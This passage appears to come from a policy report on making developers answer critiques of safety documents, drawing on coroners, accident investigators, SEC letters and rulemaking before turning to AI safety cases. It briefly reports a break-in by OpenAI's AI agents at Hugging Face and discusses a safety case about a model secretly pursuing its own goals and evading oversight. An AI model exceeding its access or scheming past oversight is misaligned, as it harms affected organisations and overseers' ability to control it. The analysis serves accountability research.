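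A member of the public who spots a missing test is therefore entitled to a reply, but the designer has to run the test only if a regulator takes up the point. Strong regulators may also leave few serious flaws for the public to find, so the low impact of public comments on reactor designs is weak evidence about a field where no regulator does comparable work first.

Some assessors suggested consulting the public earlier, before they had reached preliminary conclusions, which fits the laboratory evidence on accountability.

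### Coroners' recommendations in Victoria

Coroners investigate sudden and unexplained deaths. In the Australian state of Victoria, they may also recommend ways to prevent similar deaths. Several public inquiries had complained that organisations ignored this kind of advice. Since November 2009, a public body that receives a recommendation has had three months to reply in writing and say what action, if any, it has taken. The court must publish the reply online beside the coroner's findings. The body does not have to follow the recommendation, and government ministers are exempt from the duty to reply.

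Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety*, surveyed organisations that received recommendations in the first 33 months, because their written replies could be unclear and unspecific. That is a serious weakness in a duty to publish answers, since the public had only the written replies.

Ninety of the 153 organisations approached completed the survey, and their responses covered 164 recommendations from 74 cases. Respondents could give several reasons or prompts for each recommendation.

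| What the organisation did | Recommendations | Most common reasons or prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 60 (37%) | Preventing injury or death (93%), reputation (62%), having to publish a reply (52%) |
| Took the action, but not because of the recommendation | 59 (36%) | Its own investigation (47%), the death itself (41%), the coroner's investigation (20%) |
| Did not take the action | 45 (27%) | Impractical (40%), irrelevant to its work (36%), too expensive (24%) |

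The 37% figure slightly overstates how much organisations had done, because in nine of the 60 accepted cases the organisation had decided to act but was still considering how. Without those nine, the share is 31%. The most common actions were training or education programmes and changes to policies or procedures. Only five cases involved modified equipment or products.

The duty to reply in public probably influenced some of these decisions. Organisations called it an important reason for accepting 31 recommendations, or 19% of all 164. They may have accepted many of those 31 anyway, since almost all of them also wanted to prevent deaths. But the figure leaves out any organisations that acted early because they expected a recommendation, a reason respondents mentioned in six of the 59 cases where they had acted for other reasons.

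Earlier studies do not suggest a large improvement. A 2008 study found that Victorian organisations had accepted 39% of recommendations at least in part before the duty began. The share afterwards was about the same. Sutherland and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the 2008 study could not establish what had happened to another 34% of recommendations.

A 2006 review in Queensland, where public agencies had no general duty to reply, found that they had fully or partly implemented 68% of recommendations. The review did not separate action taken before a recommendation from action taken afterwards. Counting both kinds of action in Victoria gives 73%. The states and survey methods differ, so this comparison can't rule out a modest effect from a duty to reply, but it makes a large one unlikely.

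The survey also relied on organisations to describe their own behaviour. Three organisations that had received recommendations in 34 cases declined to take part before the survey reached them. Sutherland and colleagues therefore treat 27% as the minimum share of recommendations that organisations rejected.

Some rejections may have been correct. Coroners know how a person died, but they may not know what a change would cost or whether a hospital could make it work. Only 53 of the 90 organisations said they had been able to give the coroner information during the investigation. Sutherland and colleagues heard only the organisations' side and did not check whether the recommendations were impractical.

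A large share of the coroners' recommendations arrived after the organisation had acted, partly because they came nearly three years after the death on average. A shorter deadline for the reply would have done little to shorten this delay, because the investigation took about 35 months and the reply was due within three.

Answering was fairly cheap. Of the 90 organisations, 71 put the cost of preparing a reply below $20,000, including 20 that reported no cost, while one estimated more than $100,000. Acting on the coroner's recommendations cost more. Of the 74 organisations that carried out at least some of them, 42 put the cost below $50,000 and one above $1 million.

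Three-quarters of the organisations thought the duty was a good idea, and 87% supported publishing their replies, but only about half expected the duty to reduce deaths and injuries. This gap suggests that organisations may readily accept a duty to answer because it requires little of them.

### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

Coroners in England and Wales must write a prevention of future deaths report when an investigation reveals a continuing risk of death that they believe someone should act on. The report normally describes the coroner's concern and leaves the remedy to the organisation, which may know more about what is practical. When the report doesn't prescribe a remedy, a hospital can't dismiss a concern about delayed test results by objecting to the coroner's choice of software.

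The recipient has 56 days to reply, although the coroner can extend the deadline. It must describe what it has done or plans to do, with a timetable, or explain why it will do nothing. Victoria's rule is weaker because it does not require a reason for refusing to act. The Chief Coroner can publish the reports and replies, but the law sets no penalty for failing to answer.

Many replies are missing from the public record. A 2023 study by the epidemiologist Georgia Richards and colleagues covered about nine years of reports on deaths involving medicines. Of the 1,245 replies they expected to find on the judiciary's website, 630 (51%) were missing. Some organisations may have sent replies that never reached the website, so the share that never answered could be lower. Either way, readers could not learn from the missing replies whether anyone had fixed the problem.

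In 2025 the Chief Coroner began publishing a list of organisations that had not replied. The Victorian survey gives some reason to expect this to prompt more replies, because organisations there often cited their reputation as a reason to act. The effect on safety is harder to predict, because an organisation can stay off the list by replying on time, even if it writes only that it takes patient safety seriously.

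A fair test of the list would compare replies from before and after it began, checking how many arrived on time and how many contained dated commitments or reasons that addressed the coroner's concern. A rise in on-time replies alone would not show that the answers had improved. The test would also need to account for improvements in how officials track and upload replies, which would reduce the number recorded as missing even if the organisations had not changed.

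### Accident investigators who keep the file open

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft crashes and other serious transport accidents. It cannot write safety rules, so it sends recommendations to those who can act on them, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), manufacturers and airlines.

When the National Transportation Safety Board sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to reply. The Secretary must say whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of it, and explain any refusal. The public can read the recommendation and the reply. The Board also asks private companies to reply to its recommendations, but the law does not require them to.

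Unlike a coroner, the Board formally judges each answer. While a recommendation is open, the Board marks the response as acceptable or unacceptable and continues to correspond with the recipient. It can eventually close the recommendation as acceptable or unacceptable, or as "reconsidered" if the recipient persuades the Board that the recommendation was mistaken or unnecessary. This last option is useful because an organisation with a convincing objection doesn't have to make a pointless change.

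Persistence can matter when a recommendation is first refused for good reason. In July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying as TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the explosion to fuel vapour in a tank, and that December it urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require measures to keep such vapour from igniting, such as filling the empty space with nitrogen. Industry advisers to the FAA found the available nitrogen systems too expensive. FAA engineers later developed a simpler, cheaper system, and in 2008 the agency required airlines and manufacturers to reduce the risk of fuel tank explosions.

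The FAA's objection about cost was serious, and better engineering answered it. The Board's continued pressure gave the FAA a reason to keep looking for a solution, though others were pushing for one too. If the procedure had ended with the FAA's first reply, it would have recorded only a refusal. Persistence also had limits, since almost 12 years passed between the recommendation and the rule.

The Board has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations, but this figure measures something different from the 37% in Victoria. The Board may count an action that the recipient would have taken anyway, and some recommendations stay open for many years before it can count them as successes. It also chooses what to recommend and decides whether the response is good enough, and an investigator with that control could raise the rate by not asking for anything difficult.

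Even so, the Board has advantages that would make its recommendations harder to reject. Its investigators are specialists, they usually work with technical staff from the companies and agencies involved, and they can point to an accident that has already happened.

### Letters about company reports

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, must review the reports that each listed company publishes for investors at least once every three years. If its accountants and lawyers find something unclear or doubtful, they send the company a comment letter. For example, if a company says that revenue rose because of "strong demand", they may ask how much of the increase came from selling more goods and how much from raising prices.

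In the letter, SEC staff usually ask the company to reply within ten business days. The company can explain why its report was correct, promise to change future reports, or amend the published one. If the reply does not satisfy the staff, they write again, sometimes for several rounds. The company can ask the SEC to keep sensitive parts of its reply confidential.

If a company's answer is weak, SEC staff can delay its plan to sell new shares or refer a suspected violation to the enforcement division, though no fine is automatic. Larger companies must also tell investors about important comments that have been unresolved for at least 180 days. Most companies would rather revise their text than face these consequences.

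Several studies have examined whether these reviews changed companies' reports or how investors used them. In 2017 the accounting researchers Rick Johnston and Reining Petacchi found that after the reviews, share prices responded more strongly to earnings news and traders appeared to face less risk from better-informed rivals. Both results suggest investors found the companies' information more useful, but they don't directly show that it was more accurate. The SEC may also choose to review companies whose reports were already about to improve.

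The SEC announced in 2004 that it would start publishing the letters and replies, which it now does no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends. In a 2019 paper, Miguel Duro, Jonas Heese and Gaizka Ormazabal compared reviews from before and after the change. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings after a review if the review took place under the new policy. Publication therefore seems to have had an effect beyond that of private questioning by the same regulator, although the US had also tightened its accounting laws in 2002, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

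Publication can also improve reports that nobody has criticised. Stephen Brown, Xiaoli Tian and Jennifer Wu Tucker studied the sections in which companies describe the risks they face. Companies that had received no letter from the SEC changed those sections more when the SEC had commented on an industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. Because the letters were public, these companies could read the objections and correct the same weaknesses before the SEC wrote to them.

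The letters can also push companies towards ways of boosting profits that are harder to detect. In a 2020 paper, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found that after receiving a letter, companies relied less on accounting estimates to boost their reported profits, because the letters had made that riskier, and more on changes to the business itself. For instance, a company can raise this year's profit by cutting research or maintenance, and an accountant reading its report may find nothing wrong.

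The exchange between Anthropic and METR is more like an SEC review than a public comments website, although METR could not require an answer and some of Anthropic's replies stayed private.

### What separates the stronger duties from the weaker ones

| | Who criticises | Reply due | What happens after a poor reply | Best evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK reactor designs | Anyone | 30 days, as a target | The critic can comment again, and regulators may take up the point | 83 and 73 comments answered, with no change traced to one |
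| Coroners in Victoria | A coroner | 3 months | The public can read it | 37% accepted, 27% rejected, 36% already done or done for other reasons |
| Coroners in England and Wales | A coroner | 56 days | No penalty, but a public list of those who don't reply | 51% of expected replies missing in a study of medicine deaths |
| NTSB recommendations to the Department of Transportation | Accident investigators | 90 days | The Board marks the reply unacceptable and keeps asking | The Board reports that recipients adopt more than 80% |
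| SEC comment letters | Accountants and lawyers | 10 business days, usually | More letters, delays to share sales or enforcement | Investors found reports more informative |

The strongest evidence of better documents comes from the SEC, where expert critics ask about particular passages and follow up if the answer is poor. These features occur together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each one contributes. The SEC's power to threaten a company's plans to raise money may matter more than any of them.

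Making a criticism specific is not enough to get it accepted. In Victoria, organisations understood what the coroner wanted in 93% of cases but still rejected more than a quarter of the recommendations. A general concern can also be useful if the critic knows less than the organisation about possible remedies, which is the reasoning behind the English and Welsh reports. But a general concern gives the organisation more freedom to choose an easy remedy, so somebody needs to check whether the remedy dealt with the danger.

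Public access brings in objections that experts might miss, but most people at the reactor meetings wanted to discuss matters outside the assessment. The attendee who brought a UN data table got a much more informative response than someone asking for general reassurance about quality. Who has the relevant expertise depends on the point being raised, and it may be a member of the public.

Reactor design assessment most resembles the review of an AI safety case. In both, the developer argues before wide use that a complex system will be safe, holds most of the technical information, and has commercial or security reasons to keep some of it private. Coroners and accident investigators can usually begin with a death or a crash, whereas a critic of a safety case may have only a doubtful step in its argument to point to. SEC letters are a better match for the exchange between critic and developer,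 because a company revises its reports regularly and the same reviewer can check whether the next one includes the changes the company promised.

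## Which critiques get made, and which must be answered

A duty to answer critiques can only lead to repairs of flaws that somebody points out. Suppose a safety case contains 20 unsupported inferences, readers of the published version can see enough to judge 10 of them, and critics object to four. If the developer would have fixed one of those four anyway and a strict panel makes it fix them all, the duty adds three repairs and leaves 16 flaws in place. Bad critiques also take staff time away from answering good ones.

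### Who comments on US rules

Anyone may comment on a proposed federal rule. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that businesses sent about 57% of them and public interest groups 6%. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose.

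The imbalance can be larger when a rule is very technical. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 EPA rules that limit toxic air pollution from particular industries, such as boat manufacturing and coke ovens.

| | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts with the EPA before the proposal, per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
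| Average share of comments | 81% | 4% |
| Rules on which they commented | All | 48% |

Commenters raised about 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule. The EPA turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

The law students who classified the changes often disagreed, especially about changes that favoured public interest groups, so the exact figures are uncertain. A weaker rule may also be more accurate, because the EPA had to base these limits on what the cleanest existing plants achieved, and the companies that ran the plants had the data.

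Much of the imbalance arises because a rule's costs can fall on a few companies while its benefits are spread across many people. If a rule would cost ten companies $5 million each, each can sensibly spend $100,000 opposing it, but if it is worth $1 each to 50 million people, none of them has a reason to spend an afternoon on it. Murphy (2012) compares procedural rights to hammers for pounding agencies, and expects regulated companies to hit harder because they can pay for lawyers, consultants and scientists.

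Expertise may help commenters more than political spending does. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, a draft paper by Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), examined 264,709 comments on the financial rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Wealthier organisations commented more often, and agencies were more likely to use text from their comments when explaining the final rule. This advantage seemed to come largely from the technical and legal sophistication of their comments, and campaign donations and lobbying budgets explained little of it. Organisations with more members were no more successful. But shared text shows only what an agency chose to discuss, and an earlier study of one financial regulator found no link between a commenter's resources and the changes it won.

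Walters (2019) traced every petition for a new or changed rule that three agencies received between 2000 and 2016. Businesses petitioned more than other groups, but the agencies treated petitioners roughly evenly and mostly used petitions to update or soften existing rules. The people who judge objections can therefore treat them fairly and still receive most of them from one side.

An AI developer's best-funded critics might be its own customers. A drug company whose chemists are often blocked by the assistant's safeguards has a commercial reason to object that a threshold is too strict, and the developer has a commercial reason to agree. The objection may be correct. But if most critiques come from customers, the developer could accept many of them and steadily loosen its protections. The people who would suffer in a catastrophe are numerous and scattered, so they depend on a few nonprofits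 and academics to submit critiques on their behalf.

### Thousands of copies of one letter

Advocacy groups sometimes try to make up for this by asking supporters to send near-identical letters. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) describes a study of about 1,000 such campaigns on 21 proposed EPA rules. The median campaign produced 408 submissions, and a few very large ones raised the average to 10,487. The researchers compared the campaigns with comments that companies and organisations wrote individually.

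| | Mass campaigns | Individual comments from organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged in the EPA's published answers | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of times the EPA cited each | 3 | 14 |
| Match between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The EPA answered most campaigns, but the campaigns did not lead to substantive changes. When the researchers extended the work to 22 rules, they found that the EPA also cited campaigns at a lower rate than other comments. A match does not prove that a comment caused a change, but the low figure for campaigns suggests they had little influence. The typical letter had 223 words and little evidence, so an agency looking only for reasons to change its rule would usually have found few.

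Most agencies use software to sort these letters. In the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, Reeve Bull, then research director of the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies government procedure, said the software shows staff which comments are identical or, for example, 95% the same. Staff can then deal with 100,000 copies quickly. The speakers agreed that many people treat commenting as a vote, while agencies look for information. Agencies mostly set aside the number of people who agree.

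The Center for Progressive Reform objects to dismissing a letter just because a campaign group suggested its wording, since companies also pay professionals to draft their comments. This is a good argument for answering the reasons in a form letter once, but not for repeating the answer for each of 100,000 copies.

But sorting by similarity can hide new information. Suppose the biologist from the earlier example signs a campaign's letter against the AI assistant and adds one sentence saying the testers had switched off web search. The letter is still 96% identical to the campaign's other letters, so a busy employee might never read the extra sentence.

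People without technical training also tend to describe their experience instead of making a technical argument. Holm and Goodwin (2025) argue in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* that courts mostly fault agencies for ignoring expert arguments, so agencies have little reason to look for evidence in personal accounts. Organised groups, by contrast, send very long submissions that seem designed to "pack the record" for a later lawsuit. Yet a personal account can be relevant even if it contains no data. For example, if a laboratory technician wrote that trainees solve most of their problems by searching online forums, that would bear directly on whether a test without web search is informative.

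Campaigns would also ignore most safety cases. According to *Public Pressure*, they draw attention to a small portion of policies. A famous company's new model might attract a million letters while a smaller developer's riskier model attracts none.

### Objections meant to cause delay

Some critics gain from the time it takes to answer them. In the US, anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act on a safety concern, and makers of brand-name drugs have used these petitions to object to cheaper generic copies. Preparing a petition takes some lawyers' and scientists' time, but a brand-name company may earn millions of dollars for every extra week without competition.

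Congress passed special rules in 2007 for petitions that could delay a generic drug. The legal scholars Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti studied the petitions filed under those rules between 2011 and 2015. Brand-name companies filed most of them, often shortly before a patent or other legal protection ran out, and the FDA denied 92%. A company may sincerely believe that a copy of its drug is unsafe and still have its petition denied. But at that success rate, a critic would have little reason to keep filing to win the FDA's agreement, though it might keep filing to cause delay.

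A single company can also file repeatedly. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission accused the drug maker ViroPharma of making 43 submissions to the FDA and bringing three court cases to delay generic versions of its antibiotic Vancocin. Courts dismissed the commission's case because the conduct had ended years earlier, without deciding whether it had been illegal.

The FDA must respond to these petitions within 150 days, but it may not delay a generic drug because of a petition unless a delay is necessary to protect public health. The petitioner must certify when it learned of the problem and who is paying for the petition. The FDA can reject a petition at once if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific issue on its face.

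AI developers would be similarly tempted to delay their rivals if a release had to wait for answers to every critique. A company three months behind its rival could commission 50 plausible objections to the rival's safety case. Letting releases go ahead before critiques are answered would remove this incentive but lose the benefits of having answers before release. The FDA's rule suggests a compromise: someone other than the developer decides whether an objection is serious enough to justify waiting.

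Knowing who paid for a critique helps, but does not always reveal whose interests it serves. *Comments that Count* (2026) reports that after the SEC changed proposed rules in ways that favoured company managers, the share prices of the companies it cited in connection with those changes fell when the final rule was released. The managers had apparently used their companies' comments to protect themselves at the shareholders' expense.

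### When objections cost almost nothing to write

Agencies received fake comments before modern language models existed. In 2017 the FCC received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which governed how internet providers treat traffic. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student submitted using software.

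Language models make fake comments harder to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposal to change Idaho's Medicaid health programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all comments, and people who later tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency which comments were his. In 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments opposing limits on gas heaters through a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy. When staff contacted a few of the people named on them, some said they knew nothing about the comments. The regulator's board narrowly rejected the limits, though it might have done so without the comments.

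Bull recalled that most agencies had thought computer-generated comments were easy enough to recognise, but they formed that view before today's models existed. The older fakes also mattered less for a duty to answer than one might expect from their numbers, because most stated opinions, which an agency could group together without answering each one.

A current model can write specific, distinct objections. For example, it could write that the developer in the example never tested its assistant in French, with a calculator, or after a long conversation about something else. Each objection would probably count as significant under the test that US agencies use. That test has been useful partly because an expert used to need several days to write a detailed technical comment.

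Suppose a developer receives 40 critiques, ten of them sound, and has 400 hours of expert time. A quick first reading keeps nine of the sound critiques and three of the unsound ones.

| | Before | After objections become cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques received | 40 | 4,000 |
| Sound ones among them | 10 | 30 |
| Kept after the first reading | 12 | 424 |
| Share of those that are sound | 75% | 6% |
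| Expert time for each | 33 hours | 57 minutes |

The first reading is equally accurate in both cases, and the developer now has three times as many sound critiques. But fewer than one in 15 of the critiques the developer examines is sound, and it has less than an hour for each. It would probably answer most of them with text from its own model, and then neither side would have thought about the objection.

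Making objections easier to produce could also reduce the imbalance between rich and poor critics. If wealth buys influence mainly through expertise, as Carpenter and colleagues suggest, a nonprofit with two employees gains more from an AI research assistant than a bank with 200 lawyers does. A model could help the nonprofit check the statistics in a 300-page risk report or rerun a published test. Test results are harder to fake than arguments, so a critic who supplies them has a good claim to an early answer.

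### Seeing enough to object

Better writing tools cannot help a critic who lacks the evidence. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information, and that this information rarely includes a test's exact conditions or shows whether the developer softened a negative finding. The biologist could object to the missing web search only because the safety case disclosed it. If the developer had published only the 30% score, the inference would have been just as weak, but nobody outside could have known. A duty to answer could therefore give developers a reason to publish less, unless another rule sets a minimum for disclosure.

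Invited reviewers can see more, but readers may not be able to follow the resulting argument. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The developer could then give those reviewers its full answer and publish a shorter one, and the reviewers would state whether the full answer met the objection.

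### Depending on the company under review

Access usually comes from the developer, which can attach conditions to it. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, list decisions that a developer must partly give up if its reviewers are to be independent. Any one of them could have prevented the biologist's objection:

- **Who reviews, and for what pay.** The developer hires a firm that hopes to be hired again.
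- **Scope and methods.** The contract covers the model but not the tools attached to it.
- **Access.** The reviewer gets a version of the assistant that cannot search.
- **What happens to the findings.** The reviewer notices the problem but may not publish it.

Developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of reviews that use confidential material, according to Brundage and colleagues, and outsiders rarely see the contracts. Even METR, which published many unwelcome findings about Anthropic, worked under terms that let the company veto publication. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from seeking out friendly reviewers, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

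Anderljung and colleagues also suggest having several teams examine the same model and rewarding those that expose flaws. This would counter the pressure to write friendly reviews, but teams paid for each flaw would have a reason to report trivial ones. Payment would have to depend on how much each objection mattered, as judged by someone independent.

### Freedom to speak

Employees often know a safety case's weaknesses best, and outside reviewers rely on them for documents and explanations. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

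OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but it did not describe the violations.

The researchers said OpenAI had put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researchers feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

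The public evidence does not show who is right. A developer has legitimate secrets, including details of safeguards that an attacker could use, and it must be able to discipline people who leak them. But other employees have to decide what to tell the next reviewer without knowing what the three did wrong. If they say less as a result, the reviewer will raise fewer objections, whichever account is true.

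California's SB 53 offers limited help here. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or people with the relevant authority inside the company, but this protection does not cover reports to a private reviewer such as METR. Written rules agreed before each review could specify what staff may discuss and who decides doubtful cases. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection (a "safe harbour") for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices.

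### Four ways to choose what gets an answer

A lawmaker could require answers to every critique, only to significant ones, only to those from accredited reviewers, or once for each distinct issue. Suppose a developer with 500 hours of staff time receives these 1,000 submissions:

- 900 copies of a letter that opposes the release without giving reasons
- 80 different technical objections that a rival company produced with a language model, two of them sound
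- 15 accounts of personal experience, one of which reveals a real flaw
- five sound objections from specialists, two of whom are accredited reviewers

| Rule | Answers required | Time for each | Sound objections left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every critique | 1,000 | 30 minutes | None |
| Only significant critiques | 85 | 6 hours | 1 of 8 |
| Only accredited reviewers | 2 | 250 hours | 6 of 8 |
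| One answer per distinct issue | 101 | 5 hours | None, if the sorting is accurate |

Answering every critique is feasible when few people submit them. The designers of the UK's reactors did it with about two comments a month. If a developer received 1,000 submissions and spent half an hour on each, every sound objection would get a reply, but the developer wouldn't have time to rerun a test and would miss whatever it could learn only by investigating.

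Limiting the duty to answer to significant critiques removes the form letters and leaves more time for the others. In the example, it also removes the useful personal account, because the writer did not present it as a technical argument. It keeps the rival's 80 objections, which all look significant. A developer that applied this filter itself could dismiss an awkward objection as insignificant, whereas an agency that does so risks losing in court.

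Accreditation is the best filter against obstruction and floods of critiques, because a reviewer who files worthless objections can lose it. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several levels of certification and endorsements for particular specialities. But accreditation excludes the biologist and people like the member of the public who brought a United Nations table to the UK reactor meeting. The choice of accreditor also matters a great deal, because if reviewers need experience inside AI companies to qualify, developers will indirectly choose their own critics.

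Giving one answer per issue fits the evidence on mass campaigns, because thousands of copies of a letter did not get the EPA to make substantive changes. But a developer could file the biologist's point under "tests should be more realistic", answer that broad complaint with a paragraph about its commitment to realism, and never mention web search. Critics would need a way to say that their objection was in the wrong group. Grouping critiques by issue also fails against a language model that can produce thousands of distinct issues.

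The filters can be combined. The developer could have to give accredited reviewers a full answer to each objection and everyone else one answer per distinct issue. Critiques that name the disputed step and include evidence could get priority. An accredited reviewer could also adopt an outsider's objection, so the biologist could still get a full answer. Under any of these rules, someone other than the developer should make the final decision on which critiques to leave out, as the UK regulators do when a reactor designer says a comment is not its responsibility.

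## How a duty to answer could be built and tested for AI

Once an objection has passed the filters, someone has to decide what kind of answer it gets, how soon, and who checks it. Researchers and AI companies have proposed parts of a system for doing this, and a few developers have voluntarily tried parts of one. Evidence from other fields can narrow the choice of design, but only a trial with AI safety documents could measure how much a given design improves them.

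### Light and strong duties for developers

Under a light duty, a developer would publish an answer to each accredited reviewer's main objections, but nobody would rule on the answers. OpenAI has come close to doing this once. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to exceed the company's danger thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. An appendix to OpenAI's model card lists the recommendations it implemented and those it did not adopt. But OpenAI decided what kinds of recommendation were in scope, and METR needed the company's approval to publish an account of the review.

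A strong duty would make the developer answer before release and let a regulator, auditor or panel send a poor answer back. Published proposals contain most of the pieces:

- *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should have to present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator.
- *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that outside groups with no financial stake comment on a company's risk report and its redactions. The company would have a chance to respond before release.
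- Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, recommend that developers respond to structured challenges and supply missing information, over several rounds if necessary.
- Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the whole industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate.

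| | Light duty | Strong duty |
|---|---|---|
| Which critiques | Accredited reviewers' main objections | The same, plus outsiders' objections that a reviewer adopts |
| When the answer is due | Within 30 days of the review | Before release |
| Who judges it | Readers | A technical panel, regulator or auditor |
| After a poor answer | Bad publicity | The developer answers again, runs a test or withdraws the claim |
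| Main weakness | A polite refusal is enough | Delay, and answers written to please the judge |

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report illustrates the difference. A light duty would have made Anthropic explain why it had dropped an assumption from its earlier report. It would have done less about the ten objections that needed new tests or analysis, because Anthropic could have answered each with a paragraph. A panel could have told the company to do that work or withdraw the claim.

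How much the strong duty requires depends heavily on which grade of objection triggers it. METR graded none of its objections as critical, so a duty limited to critical objections would have required no answers. Extending it to significant objections would have given the panel eight answers to judge.

*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that writing a safety case harms researchers' thinking, because they start from the position that the model is safe and look for support. This is a problem for both versions, and having to win over a panel could make it worse. A partial remedy would be to require each answer to include the best evidence for both the critic's side and the developer's.

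### General rules and individual decisions

If governments adopted the approach in *Affirmative safety*, a regulator would set risk thresholds for all developers and then decide whether each developer's evidence was good enough. Critics could challenge either decision.

An objection to a general rule can fix the same problem at every company. If the biologist persuaded the regulator that tests must include every tool that customers will have, no developer could leave out web search again. US agencies already have to answer such comments, so lawmakers would not need to invent a new procedure. But a major rule can take years, a delay that critics partly blame on court review, and by then the models may work differently.

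An objection to the regulator's acceptance of a particular safety case is more urgent and usually narrower. The biologist would ask why the regulator had accepted a 30% score from a test without search. The regulator would only need to explain why it found the developer's answer adequate, not repeat the developer's whole argument. If it assessed 30 safety cases a year, each case drew eight significant objections, and each explanation took ten hours, the explanations would take 2,400 hours a year, which is the work of fewer than two full-time employees.

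The regulator should write these explanations before it accepts the case, while it can still change its mind. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear regulators leave time for this by closing public comments on a reactor design about four months before their assessment ends. An AI regulator would have to do the same work within weeks.

Answering individual critiques can also show the regulator where it needs a general rule. If critics make the same point about three companies' safety cases, the regulator should consider settling it for all of them.

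### What an answer should contain

An answer should quote the objection, identify the step it disputes, and then either accept the objection and revise the safety case, reject it with evidence, or name a test and a date.

A real critique shows how this might work. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It argued in part that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do so, because ordinary oversight prevents less stealthy people from causing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues replied that people have caused enormous damage without stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike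 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

Google DeepMind could have answered in any of these ways:

| Answer | What it must include | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and revise | The old and new text, and whether any decision changes | "Our argument covers only systems where no single change can cause severe harm. The model will not have access to other systems." |
| Reject with evidence | Evidence about the disputed step, and a result that would change the developer's mind | "Here are all the systems the model can change. Two engineers must approve each change, and they caught all 50 harmful changes in a drill." |
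| Name a test and a date | The method, the pass mark, and a safeguard until the results arrive | "By 1 March, outside testers will try to get 100 harmful changes past our reviewers. Until then, the model can't submit changes." |

If the disagreement is about how much risk to accept, the developer should say so and explain its choice.

Barrett and colleagues also want developers to state which changes to the model or its use would invalidate a safety case. Each answer should likewise state which changes would invalidate it, so readers can tell when it no longer holds. If the developer learns that an answer is wrong, it should publish a correction, much as UK reactor designers must tell a commenter if the response they gave has to change.

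These requirements would have settled whether Google DeepMind had used the Gemini safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. Barrett and colleagues could not tell, although they had some clarification of the main claim before they began and the company could comment on a draft of their paper. Other readers would also have learned from a published answer how to treat the document.

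### A public answer and a confidential one

When a good answer contains secrets, the developer could give the full data and reasoning in a confidential version. The public version would give the conclusion, as much of the reasoning as possible, and a note wherever something is missing. An outside reviewer would read both and publish a short statement on three points:

1. whether the full answer meets the objection
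2. whether the public version gives a fair impression of the full one
3. whether the developer had a good reason for each omission.

METR and Anthropic did something like this over one objection. Anthropic had scanned the environments in which it trains its models for incentives to seek power. METR at first considered the lack of information about these scans a significant issue, but downgraded it to a minor one after Anthropic privately shared more results. METR did not give readers the full results, but it told them that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that Anthropic had done a basic human review of those.

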